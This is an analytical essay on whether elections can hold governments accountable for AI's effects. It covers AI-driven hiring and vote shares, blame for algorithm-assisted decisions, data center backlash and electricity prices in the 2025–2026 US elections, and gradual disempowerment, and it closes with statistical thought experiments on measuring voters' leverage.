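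The Democrats' vote share rose by an estimated 3.4 percentage points where AI tightened the labor market by one standard deviation more. The gain was about five points in Republican-leaning areas and two in Democratic strongholds. In surveys, moderates accounted for most of the increase in support for Joe Biden and also reported lower unemployment and a better economy, which looks like economic voting. But some of the Democrats' gain came from educated workers who already leaned left and were attracted by AI jobs.

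The size of the estimate is a reason for caution, because one standard deviation is an increase of only about 0.1 percentage points in the share of vacancies that involve AI. In a county with 10,000 vacancies, that is about ten jobs, which could hardly change thousands of votes by themselves. Antoniades and colleagues argue that AI adoption improves the wider local economy, and they adjust for robots, import competition and Covid-19. AI vacancies may still be a marker for prosperous, educated counties that were moving towards the Democrats for other reasons.

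If the estimate is right, voters rewarded Biden for a hiring boom that began with a private company's product, much as Latin Americans rewarded their presidents for high commodity prices. Voters who reward a government for AI hiring might also punish one for AI layoffs. The evidence on that so far comes only from surveys, because no election study has isolated the effect of jobs lost to AI.

### Where the blame goes and what the measures record

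Suppose a government is heading for a 51.5–48.5 win before AI adds two percentage points to unemployment, and no party could have prevented any of the increase. Whether the government still wins depends on whom voters blame.

| Whom voters blame | Votes lost per point of unemployment | Government's vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, for running the economy badly | 1 point | 49.5% | Loses |
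| Foreign competitors, and the government for letting them in | 1 point | 49.5% | Loses |
| The firms that cut the jobs | 0.25 points | 51% | Wins |
| The government, for permitting the technology | 1.5 points | 48.5% | Loses |

The economic vote is six times as strong in the last row as in the row above it, although changing the government would save no jobs in either case. Blaming foreigners does not change the defeat rate, but it gives the next government a mandate for tariffs, which do not bring back work that software now does.

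The evidence on robots suggests that voters' mistakes about trade may have kept the economic vote strong. In both Margalit's data and Borwein's experiment, voters seem to react more strongly to offshoring. If voters came to see that technology was responsible and, like many of Ladreit's respondents, thought firms were justified in using it, they might punish governments less, and the economic vote would weaken because voters understood the economy better.

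The opposite result is also possible. In 2026 polls, Trump rated poorly on AI and many respondents wanted workers protected, and these attitudes could turn into anger at officials for permitting the technology. That probably depends on an opposition party taking up the cause, which Battiston and colleagues think parties have good reason to avoid.

Estimates of economic voting also depend on which economic indicator is used. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that Americans expect AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to both growth and unemployment, and the government gains one point of vote share from the growth but loses one from the unemployment. Its vote share would not change, and a researcher who looked only at growth would wrongly conclude that voters had stopped responding to the economy.

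### Officials who follow an algorithm

When the government itself uses AI to make a decision, the concern is that nobody will seem responsible for it. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, list a loss of human accountability among the ways AI could threaten the foundations of democracy. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe how this might happen: AI moves officials' discretion between levels of government rather than simply removing it, which can split responsibility among more people. If a bail algorithm errs, for example, voters could blame the judge who followed it, the agency that bought it, the legislators who required it or the company that built it. Goldsmith and Yang also see a gain for accountability, because automated systems can make decisions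 more consistent and easier for managers to check.

Both works describe a possible effect on voters but don't measure it. Experiments in 2021 and 2022 tested part of this idea by telling Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

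Following an algorithm's advice did not shield the judge from blame. In the first two samples, with 2,765 people in all, respondents blamed a judge who followed the advice slightly more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. They blamed a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice to jail the driver about 6% more than one who decided alone. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce blame for the judge. The advice had no detectable effect on whether they would vote for the judge. In a third sample of 1,423 people, the differences in blame were not statistically significant. Many respondents thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, which may explain why following the algorithm did not reduce blame.

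In other experiments, advice did reduce blame. Participants read about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare, and held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed. The reduction was about as large when a human adviser had contributed. In both sets of experiments, then, people treated advice from a machine much like advice from a person. A biased decision may seem to come from the advice more than a bad guess about a driver does.

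Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that whether an AI system was explainable did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. People blamed designers and users more when they considered the outcome unfair or harmful.

The options that researchers offer also shape the answers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some of it to the AI and when they can't. Elections resemble the case where they can't, because the AI is not on the ballot. In one scenario from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a city employee uses AI to summarize public feedback. Respondents rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility, but they are not given the option of ranking the mayor, whom voters could remove.

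Officials may use algorithms as cover even if the public does not accept the excuse. The economist Alex Albright found that when a risk score recommended leniency, Kentucky judges were about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline bail cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. In *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy*, Wenzelburger considers whether American politicians adopt criminal justice algorithms for the same reason.

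Citizens can also approve of a government's use of AI while feeling that they have less power over it. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read about AI bringing benefits in routine government tasks trusted the government somewhat more than those who read about humans doing the work, but felt less in control. If they voted according to their trust, the incumbent would gain support even though voters felt they had less influence.

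The evidence on public reactions to these systems comes from surveys and hypothetical stories, and researchers have not yet measured how a real automated decision affected an election. In one suggestive case, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that scored applications for risk. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Two months later, in an election dominated by the pandemic, his party gained a seat and came first again, and he remained prime minister.

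## Data centers and electricity bills in the US elections of 2025 and 2026

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which use a great deal of electricity. Each data center needs land, a power supply and often a tax break, and officials have to approve most of this. When electricity bills rose in the mid-2020s, American voters could therefore connect the increase to AI companies and to particular politicians, which they can seldom do with a job lost to software. If voters can use elections to control any of AI's effects on them, electricity bills should be one of the easier cases.

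### Two regulators lose in Georgia

Georgia elects the five members of its Public Service Commission, which decides what Georgia Power, the state's main utility, may build and how much it may charge. All five were Republicans when two of them, Tim Echols and Fitz Johnson, came up for election in November 2025. The Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard beat them, each with more than 60% of the vote, after campaigning on rising bills.

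Responsibility is unusually clear in this office because the commissioners vote on rates themselves. It is less clear how much data centers contributed to the defeats. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win in Virginia, New Jersey, and Georgia*, wrote that data centers played a part in all three states' results, but noted that no exit polls showed whether data centers had driven votes. Part of the rise in Georgia's bills came from two nuclear reactors that had run far over budget. Atlanta was also electing a mayor that day, which probably brought out Democrats in a year of low turnout.

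In December 2025, after the defeats but before the winners took office, the commission unanimously approved Georgia Power's plan to add about 10,000 megawatts of capacity, mostly for data centers. When the two Democrats joined in January, Republicans still held three of the five seats.

### How a data center affects other people's bills

In much of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, data centers can affect electricity bills through auctions held by PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in 13 states. The auctions pay power plants to guarantee future supply. *‘People really effing hate data centers’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the increase in the 2025–26 auction to data centers, which cost customers $9.3 billion in higher rates. The Institute for Energy Economics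 and Financial Analysis, a think tank, estimated that this added about $16 a month to the average household bill in Ohio. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the link.

The auction covers the whole region, so a data center in Virginia can raise bills in Ohio. Ohio residents may therefore pay more because of decisions by officials they can't vote for.

### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress, while well-funded groups supporting the AI industry struggled to turn their money into victories (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). In the states, Democrats had gained a net 262 legislative seats by November 5 and were on course to control at least 50 of the 99 chambers (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They had last held a majority of chambers before the 2010 elections.

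They also ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. All three states are major sites of data center construction, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the winners had taken hard-line positions against such construction. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the incumbent, Greg Abbott. Term limits kept the governors of Ohio and Georgia off the ballot, so voters there could punish only the governors' party.

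Ohio's Senate race came closer to a judgment on one politician's record. Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the sitting senator, Jon Husted, by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers". Husted had worked on deals with data center companies as lieutenant governor, and his defeat did not undo them.

By the end of the campaign, many Republicans were also campaigning against data centers. Both candidates for governor of Ohio, the Democrat Amy Acton and the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy, had proposed moratoriums. In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers supported a one-year moratorium but lost. In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds proposed restrictions and won the governorship. Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for grid upgrades that data centers required, but it failed to pass.

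In Barro's and Ferejohn's models, fear of defeat leads politicians to adapt before anyone votes. This adaptation also makes election results harder to interpret. An Ohioan who wanted a moratorium could have voted for either candidate for governor, so Acton's victory is a poor measure of how much the issue mattered.

### Forty-seven local votes, or forty-one

Voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centers on November 3. Supporters of restrictions won nearly all of them, but published totals differ. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 46 wins out of 47. Bonatesta's count for Ballotpedia, a reference site on American elections, was 40 out of 41.

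The two lists include different measures. Much of the gap is in Maine, where Lundry counted seven moratoriums and Bonatesta counted three. Ballotpedia also reports 46 wins out of 47, but for a different set of votes. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, gets that total by adding six wins from earlier in the year to the 40 on November 3. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), excludes those earlier votes.

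The only exception on either count was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

Most results were lopsided. The side seeking restrictions won a median of 77% of the vote in Lundry's data, and 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. The wording seems to have mattered. The restricting side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. It averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers at all, but only 51% in votes on procedural rules.

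These results don't show that nearly every American town would vote the same way. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that 31 of the 38 measures known by September had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. Opponents therefore chose many of the places that voted, and they were most likely to collect enough signatures where opposition was strong.

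A direct vote, unlike an election, lets voters reverse a decision without working out which officials were responsible, removing them from office, or waiting for a successor to do better. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres for data centers. Residents petitioned for a referendum and overturned all four, each with about 80% of the vote. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then, so the vote may have done more to block future projects than the original one.

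Nine of the 41 ballot measures in Bonatesta's count were only advisory, so officials did not have to follow them. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's survey of the measures, reports that no state held a statewide vote. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts but did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed. In some places, disputes over data centers also led to recall elections, in which voters can remove an official before the term ends.

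### Did data centers cost incumbents votes?

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) compared the results with the magazine's ratings of members of Congress, from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated by the day after the election, 13 were boosters. The article also puts the share of boosters among defeated Republican senators at 60%, but its count is two out of five, or 40%.

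The House figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won, which is not in the article. Suppose 200 House Republicans ran again and 15 lost.

| Boosters among the 200 | Boosters who lost | Others who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 174 | 13 of 174 (7%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| 100 | 13 of 100 (13%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |

Boosters were as likely to lose as other members in the first case and more than six times as likely in the second. Newsweek's ratings make a high share plausible, since congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. A fair comparison would also need to account for how safe each seat was, because members in marginal seats are the most likely to lose when their party has a bad year.

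*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by University of Massachusetts researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. In it, 65% opposed building data centers in their own community, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain their views, 28% mentioned harm to the environment and 15% their quality of life. The researchers suggest that Republicans' links with an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses, which is a more cautious claim than the headline.

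Voters can oppose data centers without basing their vote on the issue. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a Hart Research poll released by the advocacy group Climate Power found a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of that advantage was about data centers, and *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (Knox, 2026) reports that NBC's exit polls gave Democrats an advantage on nearly everything.

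### Counties with and without data centers

Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety, compared votes in 1,540 counties across 16 states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 percentage points further towards the Democrats than counties without them in the same state. The group found this pattern in 25 of the 27 races for governor or senator that it examined. In counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024, the gap was 2.1 points.

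Those gaps are unadjusted, and counties with data centers differ from others in ways that could affect the vote. Developers look for land, transmission lines and often a nearby city, so the counties they choose may be growing faster and attracting more newcomers. Such counties might have shifted towards the Democrats even without a data center.

Humans First's more careful comparison covers strongly Republican counties where developers had only proposed a data center. After adjusting for past votes, recent voting trends, population, race and ethnicity, and whether a county is rural or urban, the group found that the gap was 1.1 points. The listed adjustments don't include income, education or changes in electricity prices, so the counties may still have differed in important ways. The group cautions that it found an association, not proof of a cause.

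In its data, the number of Republican votes fell by an extra 1.1% in strongly Republican counties with large data centers, while Democratic votes did not change significantly. This suggests that some Republicans stayed home instead of switching sides. But in a county that splits 70–30, losing 1.1% of Republican votes reduces the party's lead by only about half a point. Most of the 2.1-point gap must come from something else, perhaps Democratic gains too uncertain to be statistically significant.

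Even if data centers caused the whole gap, an effect of this size would decide only close races. If counties with data centers cast half of a state's votes, an extra 2.2-point shift in those counties would change the statewide result by 1.1 points, which is much less than the roughly five points by which Husted lost.

The county comparison could also miss much of the effect because, like the comparisons of local inflation in 2024, it cannot detect a reaction shared by voters in every county. Higher PJM prices raise bills even for households far from a data center.

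### What voters told the pollsters

Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that concern about data centers probably changed few votes, although it acknowledges that the issue was prominent. The Tech Oversight Project, a group run by former Democratic staff members, found advertising about holding the technology industry to account in 136 federal and governors' races, including those for 74% of the House seats that the Democrats' campaign committee was trying to gain.

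Advertising on that scale leaves few similar races without such ads to use for comparison. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that the message no longer set Democrats apart once Republicans had adopted it. Alternatively, Democrats may have used it most where they expected a hard race.

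Polls seem to disagree widely about how much the issue mattered, but they asked different questions.

| Pollster | What it asked about data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Whether AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether they were crucial | About 25% |
| NBC News poll, October | Whether they were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
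| TrueDot.ai, paid for by OpenAI | Whether they were the most important issue in the respondent's vote | 3% |

Lundry breaks down NBC's 56% into 23% who called the issue crucial and 33% who called it major. The 23% is close to the AP's figure. The October poll cited by Reason also found 3%, and OpenAI did not pay for it. This matters because OpenAI builds data centers and benefits if voters seem indifferent to them.

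Many voters can consider an issue important even if very few consider it their main concern. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. Nearly every voter named several factors, so these percentages do not measure how much each issue contributed to the result.

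TrueDot also tested how much the wording of such questions matters. In late October, it surveyed 1,952 registered voters and randomly split them in half. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, then asked only the people who said yes how much. Of the whole second half, 33% said that data centers had influenced their vote.

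With about 976 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points, so the 24-point gap must be mostly due to the wording. According to Lundry, many people will give an issue some credit when asked how much it mattered, but will dismiss it if they can first say that it didn't matter. NBC's question also asked people to rate the issue's importance, so its 56% may be too high for the same reason. OpenAI's funding is less of a concern here because random assignment makes the two halves comparable regardless of who pays.

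Even the 33% does not measure how many votes changed. Suppose that data centers influenced 33 voters in every 100, but 30 of them would have voted for the same party anyway. If the other three all switched from the Republicans to the Democrats, the Democrats' lead would grow by six points. If two switched to the Democrats and one to the Republicans, it would grow by two.

It may not be possible to separate data centers from the cost of living as election issues. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, at 23%, ahead of harm from AI itself at 15%. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were a part of the problem that voters could see and vote against. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* likewise calls them a convenient proxy for wider disputes about the economy. On this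 view, data centers were part of the economic vote and may have strengthened it by giving voters someone to blame for some of the rise in prices.

### What the winners can change

Voters showed that they could remove officials who had supported data centers, whether or not that support was the voters' main reason. The effect on construction and bills depends on later action, for which there had been little time by early December 2026. The new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia do not take office until January.

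The clearest official step so far, though a small one, came on November 4, when the select board of Hollis, Maine, tightened a proposed data center moratorium before putting it to voters. The board lowered the minimum size covered from 25,000 square feet to 2,500. McCauley lists the vote for December 8. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on December 1 on bonds of up to $55 billion for two data center projects. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 on banning data centers that use 25 megawatts or more.

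Heatmap News reports that Hinojosa's victory in the Texas governor's race sent shares in AI and data center companies sharply down. Hinojosa had promised a complete pause on data center projects. The data firm Cleanview estimated that this could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned development, depending on how the state carried it out. The fall in share prices suggests that investors thought the change of governor could matter, but it isn't evidence of how much of the promise Hinojosa will keep. Democrats won the Texas House but not the Texas Senate, so any new law would need Republican votes.

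The three states also differ in how much their officials control. Most of Texas has its own grid, and the governor appoints the regulators who oversee it, so a pause there could affect Texans' bills fairly directly. In Georgia, the elected commission sets Georgia Power's rates, and a new governor cannot simply overrule it. Ohio can ban data centers within its borders, but it shares PJM's prices with 12 other states. If a ban moves a 500-megawatt project to Pennsylvania, PJM still has to find 500 megawatts. Ohioans would avoid the noise and the loss of farmland but lose the tax revenue, and they might save little on their bills.

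Governors have less control over other prices. As Barrett (2026) notes in the full headline of *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, lowering gas and grocery bills is harder. Even for electricity, a pause on data center construction mainly prevents future increases. PJM set its 2026–27 price before the election, and Ohio households will pay it whoever is governor.

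## Whether the measures would register a loss of leverage

Some researchers fear that AI will put far more than electricity prices beyond elected governments' control. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) describe a danger that Jan Kulveit and others named gradual disempowerment in 2025. If AI systems take over most of the work people do now, governments will no longer need citizens' labor or the taxes on it, and will have less reason to serve citizens. People could go on voting, and politicians could go on winning and losing elections, while government decisions no longer reflected what voters wanted.

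No one has to intend a loss of leverage, either. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a 2026 interview published by the American research organization RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux explains that each decision to delegate something to AI may make sense by itself, but millions of them could add up to a situation in which "no human is really deciding anything".

Applied to the measures of accountability, the worry becomes an argument with three premises:

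1. AI systems and global firms shape more of the results that voters care about.
2. Governments account for less of the variation in those results, so their control share falls.
3. Voters go on holding governments responsible as before.

If all three are true, defeat rates, the economic vote and the clarity findings could stay level while voters' leverage shrinks.

### How much governments control now

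The first premise is the easiest to accept, though nobody knows how large AI's influence will be. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on global GDP range from 1% to 45%.

A large AI influence on growth doesn't by itself reduce the control share, which measures how much of the variation in growth governments account for. If AI adds two points to growth every year, whoever governs, growth is higher but the share stays the same. The share falls only if AI makes growth vary for reasons unrelated to policy, or makes policy matter less. It could rise if some governments handle AI much better than others.

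The control share for economic growth was probably small before AI. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied national leaders who died in office, because the timing of such deaths is usually unrelated to the economy. Growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, but the effect was strongest in autocracies. In a democracy the successor often comes from the same party, so these deaths may understate how much voters can change growth by electing a different party. But growth also barely changed after the narrow defeats that Marx and colleagues studied.

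Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contribution of each individual leader since 1950. They first removed the ups and downs that a country shared with its region, then divided the remaining growth into the leader's effect, the country's long-run tendency and yearly noise. Their simulations use standard deviations of 1.5 points for leaders, 1 for countries and 5 for noise, which are close to what they found in real data. Those figures imply that leaders account for

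1.5² / (1.5² + 1² + 5²) = 2.25 / 28.25,

or about 8% of the variation in a single year's growth. Some of the noise cancels out over a four-year term. If it is independent from year to year, its variance drops from 25 to 6.25, and the leaders' share rises to about 24%. Growth as voters see it also includes the regional and global shocks that Easterly and Pennings removed, so the true share is lower.

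Of some 650 leaders who served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect on growth that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. Average growth during a leader's time in office was such a poor guide to that effect that assuming all leaders were equally good would have produced smaller errors.

Estimates for American states are also low. *Do leaders matter?*, a study of governors from 1963 to 2019, attributes about 5% of the variation in state GDP growth to them. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different test and found that governors affect crime and fiscal policy, but not overall prosperity. The control share therefore varies by outcome, and voters could lose their leverage over growth while keeping it over policing or public spending.

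These figures suggest that governments had limited control over growth long before AI could have reduced it. The Loop's *How three transformations blocked democratic responsiveness* draws on the political scientist Peter Mair to argue more broadly that governments have found it increasingly hard to respond to citizens' demands. If so, AI would add to an existing problem. No study has yet isolated AI's effect on the control share, so the second premise remains a forecast.

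The evidence on whether voters adjust is mixed. Latin Americans rewarded presidents for high commodity prices, and Greeks punished governments even though lenders had dictated much of their policy. Voters in highly globalized economies seemed to adjust before 2008, but Giuliani's results for later years suggest that they may go back to blaming the government in a crisis.

The third premise is more plausible for jobs than for electricity bills, which many voters in the 2026 midterms linked to data centers. Voters see much less when a company hires fewer graduates because software does the work.

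### The same defeats for a tenth of the gain

Suppose that growth over a term follows a bell curve with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The government wins 51% of the vote when growth is average, and each extra point of growth adds one point to its vote share. It therefore loses office whenever growth is below 1%, which happens in 31% of terms.

How much voters gain by removing these governments depends on how much of the poor growth the governments caused. This calculation assumes that governments' contributions and luck both follow bell curves, that a government's contribution would last into the next term, and that the challenger is average. When growth is below 1%, it is on average about 2.28 points below its long-run average. The government's expected part of this shortfall is the control share times 2.28, by the formula for separating competence from luck. Replacing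 the government therefore raises expected growth by 1.14 points if the control share is 50%, and by 0.11 points if it is 5%. The rest of the shortfall was bad luck, which would probably not have recurred even if the government had stayed.

Voters who don't notice the change remove just as many governments as before but gain only a tenth as much from doing so. The economic vote also stays the same.

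Voters who do notice might behave very differently. Suppose they think changing the government lowers growth by half a point, because newcomers need time to learn the job. They then remove only governments whose estimated contribution to growth is more than 0.5 points below average. When the control share is 50%, they still remove any government with growth below 1%. When it is 5%, growth would have to be more than 10 points below average, or below −8%, which would happen about once in 3.5 million terms. Removals would almost stop, and each point of growth would add only 0.1 points to the government's vote share, so both measures would register the loss of control.

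This depends on how much harm changing governments does. If it did none, well-informed voters would remove every government with below-average growth, which is half of them at either control share. The gain from each replacement would fall from 0.80 to 0.08 points, but the defeat rate would stay at 50% even though voters knew exactly how much leverage they had lost.

Voters might also react to a loss of control by removing every government in frustration. The defeat rate would be 100%, and the economic vote would disappear because growth would no longer affect anyone's choice. Replacement would bring no gain on average, even with a control share of 50%, because voters would remove good governments as well as bad ones.

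In another case, the government could regulate the firms but chooses not to. Suppose suitable rules would add one point to growth, but no government has tried them. Past data would show a control share of 5% because governments had all made the same choice, not because they were powerless. Voters would have good reason to blame the government. They would gain 0.11 points by replacing it with another that also left the firms alone, and 1.11 points by electing a challenger who adopted the rules.

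| Case | Defeat rate | Economic vote per point of growth | Difference between high and low clarity | Expected gain from a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control share of 50% | 31% | 1 point | As now | 1.14 points |
| Control share of 5%, voters don't notice | 31% | 1 point | Unchanged | 0.11 points |
| Control share of 5%, voters notice | Almost zero | 0.1 points | Much smaller | 0.52 points, but almost never happens |
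| Voters remove every government | 100% | None | None | None |
| Government could regulate but doesn't | 31% | 1 point | Unchanged | 0.11 points, or 1.11 if the challenger regulates |

The gains in the table do not account for any disadvantages of changing governments. The figures in the clarity column depend on the assumption that control falls equally in countries with clear and blurred responsibility.

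The example also holds the overall spread of growth constant, so luck matters more and governments matter less. If instead governments' contributions vary as much as before but the variation due to luck grows until the control share is 5%, the standard deviation of growth rises to 6.3 points. Growth is then below 1% in 44% of terms, and the gain from a replacement falls to 0.28 points. Someone who judged accountability by how often incumbents are defeated would think it had improved.

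The example so far covers selection but not the effort that fear of defeat can produce. Suppose that when the control share is 50%, extra effort adds one point to growth and cuts the chance of defeat from 31% to 16%. If the effect of effort shrinks in line with the spread of governments' contributions, the same extra effort adds 0.32 points when the control share is 5% and cuts the chance of defeat only to 26%. This still gives the government some incentive, but it would have practically none if voters had noticed its lack of control, because such voters almost never remove a government. Voters who overestimate their government's power may therefore get more effort from it than voters who judge it correctly.

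### The power to tax, license and forbid

The natural reply is that governments stay powerful as long as they can tax AI companies, license their products or ban them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the hypothesis, develops this reply furthest. It argues that people would still own the capital that earned most of the income, and that governments could tax any income that went to AI systems at rates above 50%. Few companies and states lead in AI, which makes regulation and agreement easier. The problems would also emerge gradually, so societies could respond to them as they appeared, with help from AI.

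In the notes, all humans losing power is a much smaller concern than a few people gaining too much of it, provided that AI systems reliably do what people want. But if executives and senior officials kept their influence while everyone else lost theirs, elections would give ordinary people as little leverage as if all humans had lost power. The reply is therefore a better answer to the fear that humanity will lose control than to the narrower worry about elections.

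*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be good, because people are often selfish or incompetent. Voters might get better results while having less power to change them, and would miss that power only when results got worse.

Taxation is the part of the reply with the most detailed proposals. Irwin and colleagues give a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of GDP:

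(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, but only 9% when it receives 90%. A government in that position would have to find another source of revenue or cut its spending drastically.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that companies charge for. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe 10 cents on each dollar's worth of tokens. The country where people used the model would collect the tax, even if the model ran elsewhere. The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens from outside, rely on typical usage if that failed, and inspect the system as a last resort.

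Multinational firms couldn't avoid the tax by moving their profits to low-tax countries. But Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to tax people who run models on their own machines, and that the countries where the leading AI companies are based might block the tax. A smaller country could be afraid to impose it even if it had the legal right.

Even a successful tax might weaken voters' position. Irwin and colleagues compare a government funded by AI revenue to a rentier state, which is funded by oil and so depends less on its citizens. The comparison is a reason for concern but doesn't support a firm prediction. Two of their three examples, Saudi Arabia and Oman, have never been democracies, whereas Norway has large oil revenues and voters who regularly change the government.

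Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that licenses and bans can work either. Companies cross borders more easily than the agencies that police them, and governments that buy AI for security and surveillance have reasons to keep its workings secret. Veitch expects a more serious problem as AI systems become more autonomous, because the law judges the conduct of people and organizations and cannot classify an act as legal or illegal if only a machine chose it. Veitch calls this a-legality and gives the example of AI agents that run on blockchains and control their own money.

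The practical obstacles are real, but the legal argument goes too far. The law can hold people responsible for harm they did not choose, as it does with the owners of dangerous animals, and could treat whoever builds, sells or hosts an AI system the same way. This works only if such a person exists and a court can reach them, which is why the blockchain agents are the hardest case.

Even a small town can forbid a data center, as the local votes of 2026 showed, but its employers can still replace workers with AI that runs in another state. Local officials can do a lot about AI's physical side effects, but only a national government, or several acting together, could hope to control its effect on jobs.

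None of these powers gives voters leverage if every party with a chance of winning would leave the firms alone, for fear of losing investment or falling behind other countries.

### Measuring leverage more directly

The turnover effect would come closest to measuring a loss of leverage if researchers estimated it separately for different periods. In the thought experiment, when voters don't notice the change, a narrow defeat raises expected growth by 0.5 points at the higher control share and by 0.05 at the lower one. When voters do notice, a narrow defeat still raises expected growth by 0.5 points, because they never remove a government for a smaller gain. The turnover effect would then stay the same while defeats became extremely rare, so researchers need to consider the two measures together.

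The greater difficulty is that there are too few elections. Marx and colleagues estimate the effect of a change of government on overall performance at 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.105. They use about 860 close elections over 73 years, or roughly 12 a year. Another ten years would add about 120, enough for a separate estimate with a standard error of about 0.28. If changes of government had no effect in those ten years, a comparison of the two periods would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

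An even chance of registering the loss would take about 1,080 new close elections, or about 90 years' worth. No number of new elections would give an 80% chance, because the original estimate is too imprecise. Close elections may be more frequent now than they were in 1950, which would shorten the wait but would not make the original estimate more precise. For growth, the original estimate is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.155, so there is no detectable effect to lose.

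Researchers could also track the control share, which would require yearly data on results and on who governed, for many countries over several decades. Berry and Fowler's method allows for good and bad periods that would have happened under any leader. They calculate how much of the variation in a result appears to be explained by who leads. They then shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keeping each leader's tenure the same length, and recalculate, repeating this many times. If the real order explains more than almost all of the shuffled ones, leaders probably matter.

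For example, suppose that growth is 4%, 3% and 1% in three successive years, and that one leader serves for the first two years and another for the third. Average growth under each leader explains 89% of the variation. If the one-year leader had served first, the averages would explain 57%. The real order fits better, but with only two possible orders, chance alone would produce this result half the time. The test therefore needs many leaders, and their terms must differ in length, because swapping two leaders with equal terms changes nothing. It can show whether leaders mattered over half a century, but it can hardly show whether they have mattered less since 2023.

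The control share also can't distinguish a government that has no power from one that doesn't use it. Researchers could get quicker and more useful answers by studying outcomes that a particular office directly affects. For instance, American states have different rules for electricity prices and publish prices every month, so researchers could compare what happens after changes of control without waiting for dozens of national elections.

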